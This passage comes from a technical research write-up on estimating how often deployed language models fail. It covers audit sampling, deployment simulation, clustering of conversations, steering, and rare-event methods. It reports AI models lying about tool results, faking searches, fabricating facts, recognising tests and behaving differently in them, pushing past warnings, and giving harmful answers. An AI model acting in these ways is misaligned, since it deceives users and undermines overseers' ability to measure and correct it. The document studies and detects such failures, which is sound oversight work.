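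A held-out sample, which played no part in forming or choosing the groups, removes this bias. The developer settles the rule that defines each suspicious group, then audits a random selection of unchecked conversations that satisfy it. In the example with eight suspicious groups, auditing 50 fresh conversations from each would take 400 checks. If the developer keeps only groups with at least two new failures, a group with a true failure rate of 1% passes 9% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% passes 97% of the time.

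The rule must work without knowing whether a new conversation is a failure. For example, it could select conversations within a set distance of a cluster center, or those in which the user asks for tax advice. Eyuboglu and colleagues fitted Domino on one set of images and scored it on another, but their definition lets a rule use the true labels of the new images. Bissoto and colleagues' version doesn't use labels, so it is closer to what an auditor could do.

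It is usually better to search the whole first sample and save a small number of new checks for the clusters that look suspicious. Holding back half of the original audit for confirmation would reduce the chance of seeing a rare failure at all. Suppose an audit finds one failure in a cluster of 4,000 conversations. Another 300 random checks there have about a 95% chance of finding at least one more failure if the cluster's true failure rate is 1%, but only about a 3% chance if it is 0.01%. The developer should estimate the rate from those 300 checks alone, because the original failure was the reason for choosing the cluster.

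## How developers sample and sort real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI sample real conversations uniformly, while Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic cluster them by their text. Both groups have published detailed accounts of their methods. Neither reports using activation clusters to decide which conversations to audit, but their results show how well two of the main alternatives work on real traffic.

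### OpenAI's uniform samples

Deployment simulation, a method OpenAI published in June 2026, forecasts how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams and colleagues pick random user messages from recent traffic and delete everything that came after each one in its conversation. The new model then writes the next reply. Graders check these replies for each known type of failure, and the failure rates they find are the forecasts. After the release, the same graders check a sample of real traffic to see how accurate the forecasts were.

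The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, it tracked 20 types of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine types of disallowed content across three releases. The real failure rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), and the hard prompts predicted seven (54%).

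Extremist content explains much of this gap. No model produced any in response to the hard prompts, which were designed to provoke it, so the prompts predicted no change at any of the three releases, although the real rate changed by a factor of between 2.5 and 18. A large uniform sample tracked this content even though its real rate never exceeded 5 in 100,000 replies. Excluding extremist content, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven of ten.

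The simulation did less well against the much easier method of assuming that each failure will be as common as it was in the previous release. The table shows six of the 20 failure types, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
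| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was more accurate than the old rates for 11 of the 20 types, but its average score was slightly worse. It had the smaller error for eight of the 11 types whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Its large success on lying about tools and its large error on fabricated facts almost cancel out in the score. Calculator hacking, the fake searches that first appeared with GPT-5.1, accounts for most of the remaining gap. The simulation predicted that it would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

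To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and the users' messages were the same, any difference from real traffic had to come from the simulation. These differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves users, a mismatch they have since fixed.

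Better sampling would not have prevented the error on calculator hacking. At a rate of 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, a sample of 200,000 would contain about 70 cases, with a standard error of about 12%. An auditor who reads real logs avoids this kind of error because the logs contain the replies users received.

The uniform sample also served all 20 types of failure at once. Neyman allocation would send audits to different clusters for hate than for fabricated facts, and a split that suits one failure can make the estimate for another less precise. A uniform sample of 700,000 replies is precise enough for fairly rare failures. Self-harm failures, at 3.7 per 100,000, would appear about 26 times, giving a relative standard error of about 20%.

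But that precision requires a model to grade 700,000 replies for each type of failure. If people must do the checking and can read only 3,000 replies, they will find 0.1 self-harm failures on average. Auditing some clusters more heavily therefore makes the most sense when each check is expensive or the failure is much rarer than those OpenAI tracked.

For very rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, in which the developer deliberately picks more of the conversations where the model is likely to misbehave, then adjusts the estimate to undo that "skewing". They present this as future work and do not specify the strata, so activation clusters are one candidate among several.

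### Why test failures are a poor guide to risky clusters

A developer with few known failures in real traffic might want to use failures from safety tests to identify risky clusters. OpenAI has many such tests. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests of known risks, studying behavior during training and deployment (including deployment simulation), and adversarial audits that stress-test a model.

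However, models behave differently in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that encounter a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models succeeded less often in safety tests than in comparable real situations. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model behaves well in tests only because it knows it is being tested.

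The gap was largest for the models whose outputs most often gave the wrong purpose for the test. An agent might, for example, push past a warning because it treats the test as a measure of persistence. Hsu and Arnesen checked this explanation by changing what they told the agents. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose shifted its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted the rate in the other.

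Traditional tests are also easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real traffic. It labeled 99% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Obvious cues in the format, such as exam-style questions, seemed to drive most of these judgments.

If a model can distinguish tests from real conversations this easily, its activations probably differ between them too. Clustering the two together could then separate tests from real traffic, and failures in the test clusters would not show which clusters of real traffic were risky. Failures from replayed conversations should be more useful, because the model rarely takes them for tests.

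### Anthropic's text clusters

Clio, a system built by Tamkin and colleagues, has a language model describe each conversation, then clusters the descriptions by running k-means on their embeddings. A model then reads sample conversations from each cluster and writes a title and summary. The system arranges the clusters, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy that a person can browse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so two million would cost less than $1,000 at the same rate.

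To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that text clusters capture broad subjects, but not that they separate failures from successes, because a conversation about a software bug counts as correctly sorted even if the model's claim to have run the tests is false.

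Anthropic has used Clio to find misuse that nobody would have noticed in a single conversation. One large cluster consisted of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Another cluster contained sexual role-play from many accounts that all used the same complex prompt. An auditor who drew 3,000 conversations at random might have read one or two from each group without noticing the coordination. Clusters can therefore help an audit even when they don't make its estimates more precise.

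Anthropic also used Clio when it was unsure what to look for. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, then ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude used this ability. Before the US elections that year, it selected conversations about politics and clustered them. Staff examined some of the election clusters more closely, often by running Clio again and sometimes by reading conversations. As in the activation-cluster proposal, some clusters received more attention than others. But people chose the clusters by reading the summaries, and they wanted to find rule-breaking users rather than estimate how often the model failed.

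Clio's clusters have also exposed errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations the classifiers flagged. The two measures correlated at 0.71. In clusters where they disagreed, one of them was probably wrong. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged advice on résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

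These disagreements matter for stratified audits because they show that a grader's error rate can vary by topic. Mozer and colleagues showed that strata help to correct a grader when its average error differs from one stratum to another. Text clusters seem well suited to serve as strata when errors vary by topic, as they did here.

Developers could also cluster text by the assistant's behavior instead of by topic. Clio can extract several descriptions of the same conversation, and a developer could add one of what the assistant did, such as "claimed to have run a search". Clustering those descriptions would be a stronger alternative to clustering activations than clustering users' requests would be. But the model writing the descriptions has to detect the behavior, so a lie that reads like an honest answer would still be grouped with honest answers.

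### Privacy and small clusters

For research on how people use Claude, Clio keeps only clusters that contain enough conversations and enough different accounts. This prevents a summary from describing one person or a small organization. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from the output of such systems, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum.

A limit like that would remove many of the groups an auditor cares about most. In a run on 100,000 conversations, a cluster of 50 holds one conversation in 2,000. A failure that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would appear ten times, so Clio would discard it even if all ten cases formed their own cluster. In a run on two million, the same failure would appear 200 times and could meet the limit on conversations. Clio would still discard it if nearly all the cases came from a handful of accounts, as might happen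 if one company had built an unusual product on the model.

Anthropic's safety investigations do not apply these limits. Tamkin and colleagues explain that staff need to find and act against individual accounts, so these runs keep small clusters and let authorized staff trace results back to users. To protect privacy, Anthropic restricts who can see the results. An internal audit could do the same and keep its rare strata.

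Even so, Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviors, such as a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. They also warn that the embedding model and k-means may group rare or unusual topics badly. Removing the size limits does not fix this, because it only keeps small clusters that k-means has already formed.

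If a developer must apply a minimum cluster size, it can pool the smaller clusters into one leftover stratum instead of dropping them. This avoids summarizing any small cluster and still gives every conversation some chance of being selected.

Activations need protection as well. A model computes them from the user's words, so they may reveal what the conversation was about even after the developer has deleted the text. A developer that lets users delete their conversations would have to delete the activations too. To reduce this risk, the developer can avoid storing activations and instead run the same model over the logged text when an audit begins, assign each conversation to a cluster, and keep only the cluster number. This takes extra computing power, but less than generating the replies again, because the model only processes existing text.

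OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, already run on some internal traffic. Developers can therefore read activations at scale.

### Changes in traffic

Failure rates can change considerably while a model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical type of failure varied more from week to week within a release than it changed between consecutive releases, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also adjusted its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and other settings within releases, so users were not the only cause of the weekly variation.

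A stratified estimate can be wrong if the developer uses outdated shares of traffic for the clusters. In the earlier example, stratum C holds 1% of traffic and fails 2% of the time, and the overall prevalence is 38 per 100,000. If C grows to 2% of traffic while A shrinks to 89%, the true prevalence rises to about 58 per 100,000. A developer who measures every failure rate perfectly but still gives C a weight of 1% would report 38, which is a third too low. The developer can correct this by recounting the conversations in each cluster, which requires no grading.

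Old failure rates do less harm than old weights. If the developer uses last month's failure rates to divide this month's audits among clusters, the division may no longer be the best one, but the estimate stays unbiased as long as the weights are current and every cluster gets some audits.

A new product feature can bring in conversations on subjects unlike any in the data that formed the clusters, and k-means will assign each one to the nearest center, however far away it is. A developer can watch for this by tracking how many conversations lie unusually far from every center, and can audit those conversations as an outlier stratum. Changing the system prompt could cause a similar problem across all traffic at once, because the prompt precedes every conversation and a new one may shift the activations.

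The old cluster centers are useless for a new model because a point's coordinates have meaning only within one model. Another model may use a different number of coordinates or encode the same information in different directions.

How much work this takes depends on how often the developer releases a model. OpenAI's sample of GPT-5.1 traffic begins on November 12, 2025, and its sample of GPT-5.2 traffic begins on December 11. A developer that audited once a month would have completed about one audit of GPT-5.1 before having to rebuild the clusters. It would then also have to repeat the pilot and restart the adaptive rules that improve with each label.

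### Replaying conversations to prepare new clusters

Developers can use deployment simulation to build the new clusters before release. The developer takes recent conversations with the old model, cuts each one off after a random user message, and runs the new model on what remains. The developer records the new model's activations just before its first output token and clusters them. The new model then writes its replies, and graders check a sample from each cluster. The developer can use the resulting failure rates to decide how to divide the first audit of real traffic among the clusters. On release day, the developer only has to assign each new conversation to the nearest existing cluster center.

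Audits of the old model can also help estimate failure rates in the new clusters, because every replayed conversation belongs to both an old cluster and a new one. If 60% of the conversations in a new cluster come from an old cluster with a failure rate of 2%, and the other 40% from one with a rate of 0.01%, a reasonable first guess for the new cluster is about 1.2%. The guess will be wrong if the new model has lost the weakness that caused the old failures or acquired another, but a wrong guess affects only how the developer divides the audits among clusters.

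Activations from before the first output token may be easier to reproduce than the replies. They depend only on the model and its input text, and tools called while answering cannot affect them, so replay with the same system prompt and settings should give nearly the same values as real use. Replay can therefore avoid some of the errors that made the forecast for calculator hacking inaccurate, at least for clusters built from these activations.

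Activations from later in an agent's run depend on what its tools return. Rerunning the tools can be impossible, because files and websites have changed, or dangerous, because an unreleased model could damage live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI employees. A separate model was given a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator was given the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. If the two runs were indistinguishable, the expected figure would be 50%. OpenAI later ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks to assess GPT-6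 Astra.

A developer could check whether replay is realistic enough for clustering by replaying the current model's own conversations, as Williams and colleagues did to find the source of their errors. If 3% of the real conversations fall in a cluster but 6% of the replayed ones do, the simulation is distorting the activations.

The replayed conversations also come from users of the old model. Williams and colleagues found that this mattered less than how realistic the simulation was, but they tested it only across the GPT-5 series. A model with an entirely new ability might attract requests unlike any in earlier conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest that the most recent traffic may give better forecasts than a longer history, and the same is probably true for clusters.

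### What outsiders can do without the logs

Researchers outside a company usually lack its users' conversations and, for most leading models, the activations. Public data can partly replace the conversations. WildChat contains a million chats from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats through each of three newer models to forecast the models' failure rates. The forecasts differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic.

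*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models, and 95% of the forecasts were off by less than a factor of about 11. Old requests can also reveal some new failures. WildChat requests brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the one in deployment, although the conversations are older than both the model and the behavior.

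The data worked much worse for agents. Six of the failure types, including fabricated facts and lying about tools, seemed most closely related to agentic work, and their errors were about 37 times as large as for the other types. About two thirds of the chats have only one or two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Strata built from WildChat would probably also include many clusters for short exchanges and few or none for long tasks with tools.

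Outside graders also cannot see the model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behavior rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Sheahan and Carroll add that graders cannot judge some failures without knowing what the model intended.

Outsiders could test the whole activation-cluster proposal on a model with public weights, using WildChat in place of a company's traffic, though WildChat doesn't give them a closed model's activations. The test would show whether failures concentrate more in activation clusters than in text clusters, but not how common those failures are among any company's users.

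A few outside groups now have more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot program that began in November 2026. In it, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which study the safety and inner workings of AI models, assess OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well the company's internal tests capture behaviors such as deception. An embedded assessor might be able to compare activation clusters with text clusters on real conversations, if OpenAI agreed.

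### How close anyone has come to the full proposal

Researchers have tried the parts of this proposal separately. Huang and colleagues sampled by activation cluster, but only on benchmarks. Tamkin and colleagues clustered real conversations, but by text and without estimating a failure rate. Williams and colleagues estimated failure rates from uniform samples. None of the three groups reports clustering real conversations by activations, auditing the clusters at different rates and reweighting the results. A company may have done this without publishing it.

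A developer with a large graded sample could compare activation clusters with text clusters without any new audits. For example, OpenAI's sample of GPT-5.4 traffic contains about 700,000 replies graded for 20 types of failure. At the measured rates, about 1,450 replies involve lying about tools and about 250 involve calculator hacking. OpenAI would run GPT-5.4 over the same conversations to obtain the activations, then calculate how much Neyman allocation over each set of clusters would reduce the variance of each failure's estimated rate.

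The developer would have to guard against chance patterns. If 250 failures fall at random among 500 clusters of equal size, most clusters will have none and a few will have two or three. Treating those counts as true rates would suggest that Neyman allocation cuts the variance by about 62%, even though the clusters are unrelated to the failure. The developer could remove this false gain by using half of the conversations to allocate the audits and the other half to calculate the variance.

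## Experiments on estimating failures too rare to sample

A uniform audit of 10,000 conversations has a 1% chance of including a failure that occurs once in a million. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate such low rates without waiting for a failure to occur by chance. Some make the model fail more often and then correct the estimate for the increase, while others measure near misses and extrapolate.

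A failure can be rare for two reasons. A language model picks each token at random from the probabilities it has computed, so every conversation might have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad reply. Or two conversations in two million might contain a request that always causes the failure. In the first case, an auditor could estimate the failure rate by generating many replies to any conversation, and clustering the conversations would not help. In the second, the auditor has to find those two conversations, because generating more replies to the others would not produce the failure. Most of the methods below deal with only one of these cases.

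### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws cases from a distribution in which the failure is more common, then weights each case by its true probability divided by its sampling probability. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator uses the same correction, but importance sampling lets the tester generate new replies instead of only choosing among existing ones.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in 10,000 replies. For simplicity, assume only two harmful replies are possible, a list and a poem, each with a true probability of 5 in 100,000. A tester builds an unsafe version of the model that writes each of them 25% of the time. Each harmful reply is weighted by its true probability divided by its probability under the unsafe version, which is 0.00005/0.25, or 0.0002. About 500 of 1,000 replies from the unsafe version will be harmful, so the estimated rate is 500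 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 3% of the rate. Sampling from the original model would take ten million replies to reach the same precision.

Now suppose the unsafe version writes the list half the time but the poem only once in a million replies. The list's weight is 0.0001 and the poem's is 50. In 999 of every 1,000 tests, no poem appears among the 1,000 replies, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the other test, a single poem raises the estimate to 5%, 500 times the true rate. The estimator is still unbiased, but the tester usually has no warning that the estimate is too low. The harmful replies in a typical sample all have the same small weight, so the usual formula gives a standard error of only about 3% of the estimate. If the unsafe version could never write the poem, the estimate would be too low even on average.

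Drawing a tenth of the replies from the original model caps every weight at 10 and lowers the poem's weight from 50 to about 8.5. This makes overestimates less extreme, but the chance of seeing the poem in 1,000 replies is still only 0.6%, so the typical estimate remains about half the true rate.

### Searching inputs and extrapolating from activations

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from ARC, is an early comparison of methods. It used three tiny models with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a random input would make a chosen token the model's top next-token prediction. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, with each token drawn independently. The true rates ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured these rates with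 4.3 billion inputs, then limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target token, then use importance sampling to correct for the bias this introduces. One raises the probability of every input token that pushes the model toward the target. The other changes one input token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find combinations of tokens that together make the target more likely.

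Two other methods don't need a failing input. They record activations from random inputs and estimate how often such activations would make the model pick the target. The better of the two splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 activations into about four billion artificial ones. It assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

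The input searches did best, the pairing method came next, and all of them beat plain sampling. But the comparison depended on how Wu and Hilton scored errors. For a true rate p and an estimate q, the penalty was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. This penalty is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate, 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Because the methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true rates. An auditor could not make this adjustment because it requires the true rates, which the auditor is trying to estimate.

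In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a penalty that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so they could score the unadjusted estimates. The input searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The pairing method's estimates were too high, most of all for the rarest tokens.

The paper's new method moves through activation space in stages. At each stage, it keeps the activations closest to producing the target and makes variations on them. It can then estimate a one-in-a-billion probability as the product of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this method matched or beat the others on all three models. When underestimates counted much more, the pairing method did better because it tends to overestimate. The new method assumes a particular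 shape for the distribution of ordinary activations, and where that shape fitted the extremes badly, some of its estimates were far too low.

Activations could therefore help estimate the rate of a failure that nobody has triggered. Wu and Hilton illustrate the idea with a model that computes the SHA-256 hash of its input, a kind of scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. However, neither paper tested a failure like deception, which takes many tokens and has no known boundary in a model's last-layer activations.

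### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, instead extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small sample. They define a prompt's risk as the probability that a reply to it shows the behavior, and find that the highest risks grow predictably with the number of prompts.

For example, suppose that the top 1% of prompts have a risk of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have a risk of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and the method assumes it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is therefore about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000. In practice, the method fits a line to the ten riskiest prompts in the sample.

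The main tests gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, although 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten, so a few must have been extremely far off. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

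In most of these tests, the "risk" was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating replies, but real harmful answers can take many forms. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, but 500 replies are too few to measure risks much below one in 500.

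The forecast assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as later traffic. An auditor could satisfy this assumption, at least for a while, by using a random sample of past conversations. The forecast also assumes that the ten riskiest prompts in the sample indicate what the rarer ones are like. Suppose a failure happens only when an agent uses a certain tool, which it does in one conversation in 50,000. A sample of 1,000 conversations has a 2% chance of including that tool. If it doesn't include the tool, the ten riskiest conversations are of other kinds, and a line fitted to them can't predict the failure. If a cluster isolated the tool's conversations, the auditor could sample from it and make a separate forecast for those conversations.

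### Making a model unsafe on purpose

Measuring each prompt's risk by plain sampling takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce it in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026). They tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token. When it generated 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply.

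Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of a model by *steering* it. They average the model's activations over safe examples and over unsafe ones, then add the difference (unsafe minus safe) to its activations while it writes. They also bring the steered model closer to the original, either by blending the two models' probabilities for each token or by having the original finish the reply. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

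With only 500 replies, the method could estimate risks of about one in 10,000. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling to match estimates based on 10,000 plain replies. But when the risk is one in 10,000, that many plain replies contain only one harmful reply on average, so the estimates used for comparison are unreliable. The comparison also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful reply. There is little evidence for checking the method's much lower estimates, some of which were below one in a million.

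The steered model must be able to write every harmful reply the original could. Blending it with the original model guarantees this but doesn't keep the weights small. If the original has a 10% share in the blend, each token can multiply a reply's weight by up to 10.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the highest estimated risk among the rewordings was 19%, compared with about one in a million for the original wording. Any method that groups conversations by meaning could therefore put requests with very different risks in the same group.

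Later work casts doubt on how faithfully steering reproduces real failures. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected a billion short replies to 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. This gave them hundreds of real examples even of behaviors that occurred once in 100,000 replies, such as swearing in answer to a harmless question. They tested whether methods that make a behavior more common also preserve the mix of forms it naturally takes.

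Steering often failed, and how often it failed depended more on which behavior was targeted than on how rare that behavior was. For one prompt, it produced near-gibberish containing a swear word, which the original model would almost never write. Instructing the model to show the behavior took little compute, but the match to the original model's mix of outputs stopped improving after about 100,000 runs. Training the model on real examples gave the closest match, but it took about a million runs to catch up with the methods that used less compute, because the developer first has to find the examples by ordinary sampling. The methods that preserved the mix better also estimated the behavior's frequency more accurately.

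### Clustering unfinished replies by their activations

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of activation strata for a rare failure. The method starts many replies to one prompt, pauses them every few tokens, and sorts the unfinished replies into groups. It then continues about the same number of replies from each group, copying some and dropping others.

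Suppose 990 of 1,000 unfinished replies fall into one group and ten into another, and the method continues 500 from each. Each reply in the small group then counts a fiftieth as much as before, and each reply in the large group counts about twice as much. If replies in the small group are more likely to lead to failure, this gives many more chances to observe one. Liu, Didier and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping, just as the stratified estimate is for any strata.

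The early groups come from running k-means on the model's activations, and the later ones from a grader's score of how toxic the text is so far. In one test, a 33-million-parameter model continued a children's story. Toxic continuations occurred at a rate of 1.24 per 100,000, based on about 13 cases in a million plain samples. Each method ran 40 times with 14,336 replies per run. The table shows how many plain samples each reply was worth.

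| How the method grouped replies | Value in plain samples |
|---|---|
| Activations averaged over all tokens (layer 4), then score | 2.16 |
| Activations at the latest token (layer 3), then score | 1.01 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 0.38 |
| At random | 0.18 |

Replacing the early toxicity scores with activation clusters made each reply up to six times as valuable. This suggests the activations contained information about where the story was going before the text became toxic. But the benefit depended on the layer and tokens used, and Liu, Didier and colleagues highlighted these versions after testing many. With random groups, the method was less than a fifth as efficient as plain sampling, so uninformative clusters can greatly reduce efficiency when every cluster gets an equal share.

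The same calculation gives about 0.6 for Angell and colleagues' steering method, based on the spread of results they report, so it was also less efficient than plain sampling on this prompt. Even the best grouping improved on plain sampling only about as much as Neyman allocation improved on uniform sampling in the example with three strata. The standard error from a single run was still 1.6 times the failure rate.

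Liu, Didier and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 replies per run. For three categories of request with failure rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, the average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for steering. These failures were common enough to appear in a plain sample of the same size, and each result comes from only five runs.

A developer can't pause and copy replies that are already in a log, but could apply this method to the new replies the model generates when old conversations are replayed before a release.

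### Searching for unexpected behavior

Transluce, which has concentrated on finding strange behavior, trained AI agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a behavior described in plain language for its 2025 report *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the targets included open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5 families. The report introduced a "propensity bound", a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's replies fit the description. A high bound reveals a problem, but a low one may only mean that the agents wrote poor prompts.

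A later catalog, Transluce's *WeirdChat* (2026), covers more than 1,300 behavior patterns that automated methods brought out in open models, ranging from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. Xun and colleagues measured two of these behaviors in Qwen3.5-0.8B. On test prompts, the model directly encouraged suicide in 22 of every 100,000 replies and falsely claimed to have a body in 86.

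Jones and colleagues warn that this kind of search can find behavior too rare to occur in practice, or miss behavior by searching the wrong kinds of prompts. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce said that researchers also need to learn how likely the triggering situations are in real use. They can measure this in user data, if they have it, or build realistic simulated users.

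### Comparing these methods with strata

Most of these methods need a description of the failure in advance. Steering needs examples of it, the forecasts need a test for it, and the input searches need an exact target. An auditor sampling from activation clusters can instead read the conversations and notice something odd. Goodfire's *model diff amplification* also works without a description of the failure. It exaggerates the changes that the last phase of training made to the model's token scores, so that rare side effects of that training become common enough for a reader to notice.

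The definition of a failure may also change after the audit. Liu, Didier and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold for another story, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 29 per 100,000. When they reused the steered replies, the estimate was 58% too low, because steering had targeted the narrower definition. Their own method, with early groups based on activations, was off by 1% to 2%. A stratified audit can also adapt to a new definition, because the auditor can regrade the same conversations and keep the same weights.

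Another advantage of strata is that their estimates apply directly to the logged traffic. Angell and colleagues' estimates each apply to a single prompt, so a developer needs a representative set of prompts to estimate prevalence from them. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies, using as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the models' internals. But the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and the researchers caution that the results are not estimates of prevalence in deployment.

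When the guide to risky cases is wrong, stratified sampling is usually less affected than the other methods. If every cluster gets some audits and the developer keeps a uniform reserve, bad clusters make the estimate less precise, but no audited conversation gets an enormous weight. With importance sampling, missing one form of failure can make nearly every estimate too low while the standard error looks small. An input search that finds no failures gives an estimate of zero. A forecast fitted to the wrong ten prompts can be too high or too low, and collecting more prompts of the same kind will not correct it.

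A developer could combine the two approaches by following OpenAI's suggestion to skew the sample toward likely failures. The developer could use activation clusters to choose which conversations to replay, then use importance sampling to measure the risk of each one. This works better when the risk is spread evenly across conversations than when it is concentrated in a few. Suppose a cluster has a failure rate of one in 10,000, and the developer can grade 5,000 replies. Grading one logged reply from each of 5,000 conversations gives a 39% chance of seeing a failure. If every conversation has the same small risk, generating 500 replies steered toward failure for each of ten conversations could instead give a usable estimate of the rate. But if one conversation in 10,000 always fails and the others never do, those ten conversations have only a 0.1% chance of including one that fails.
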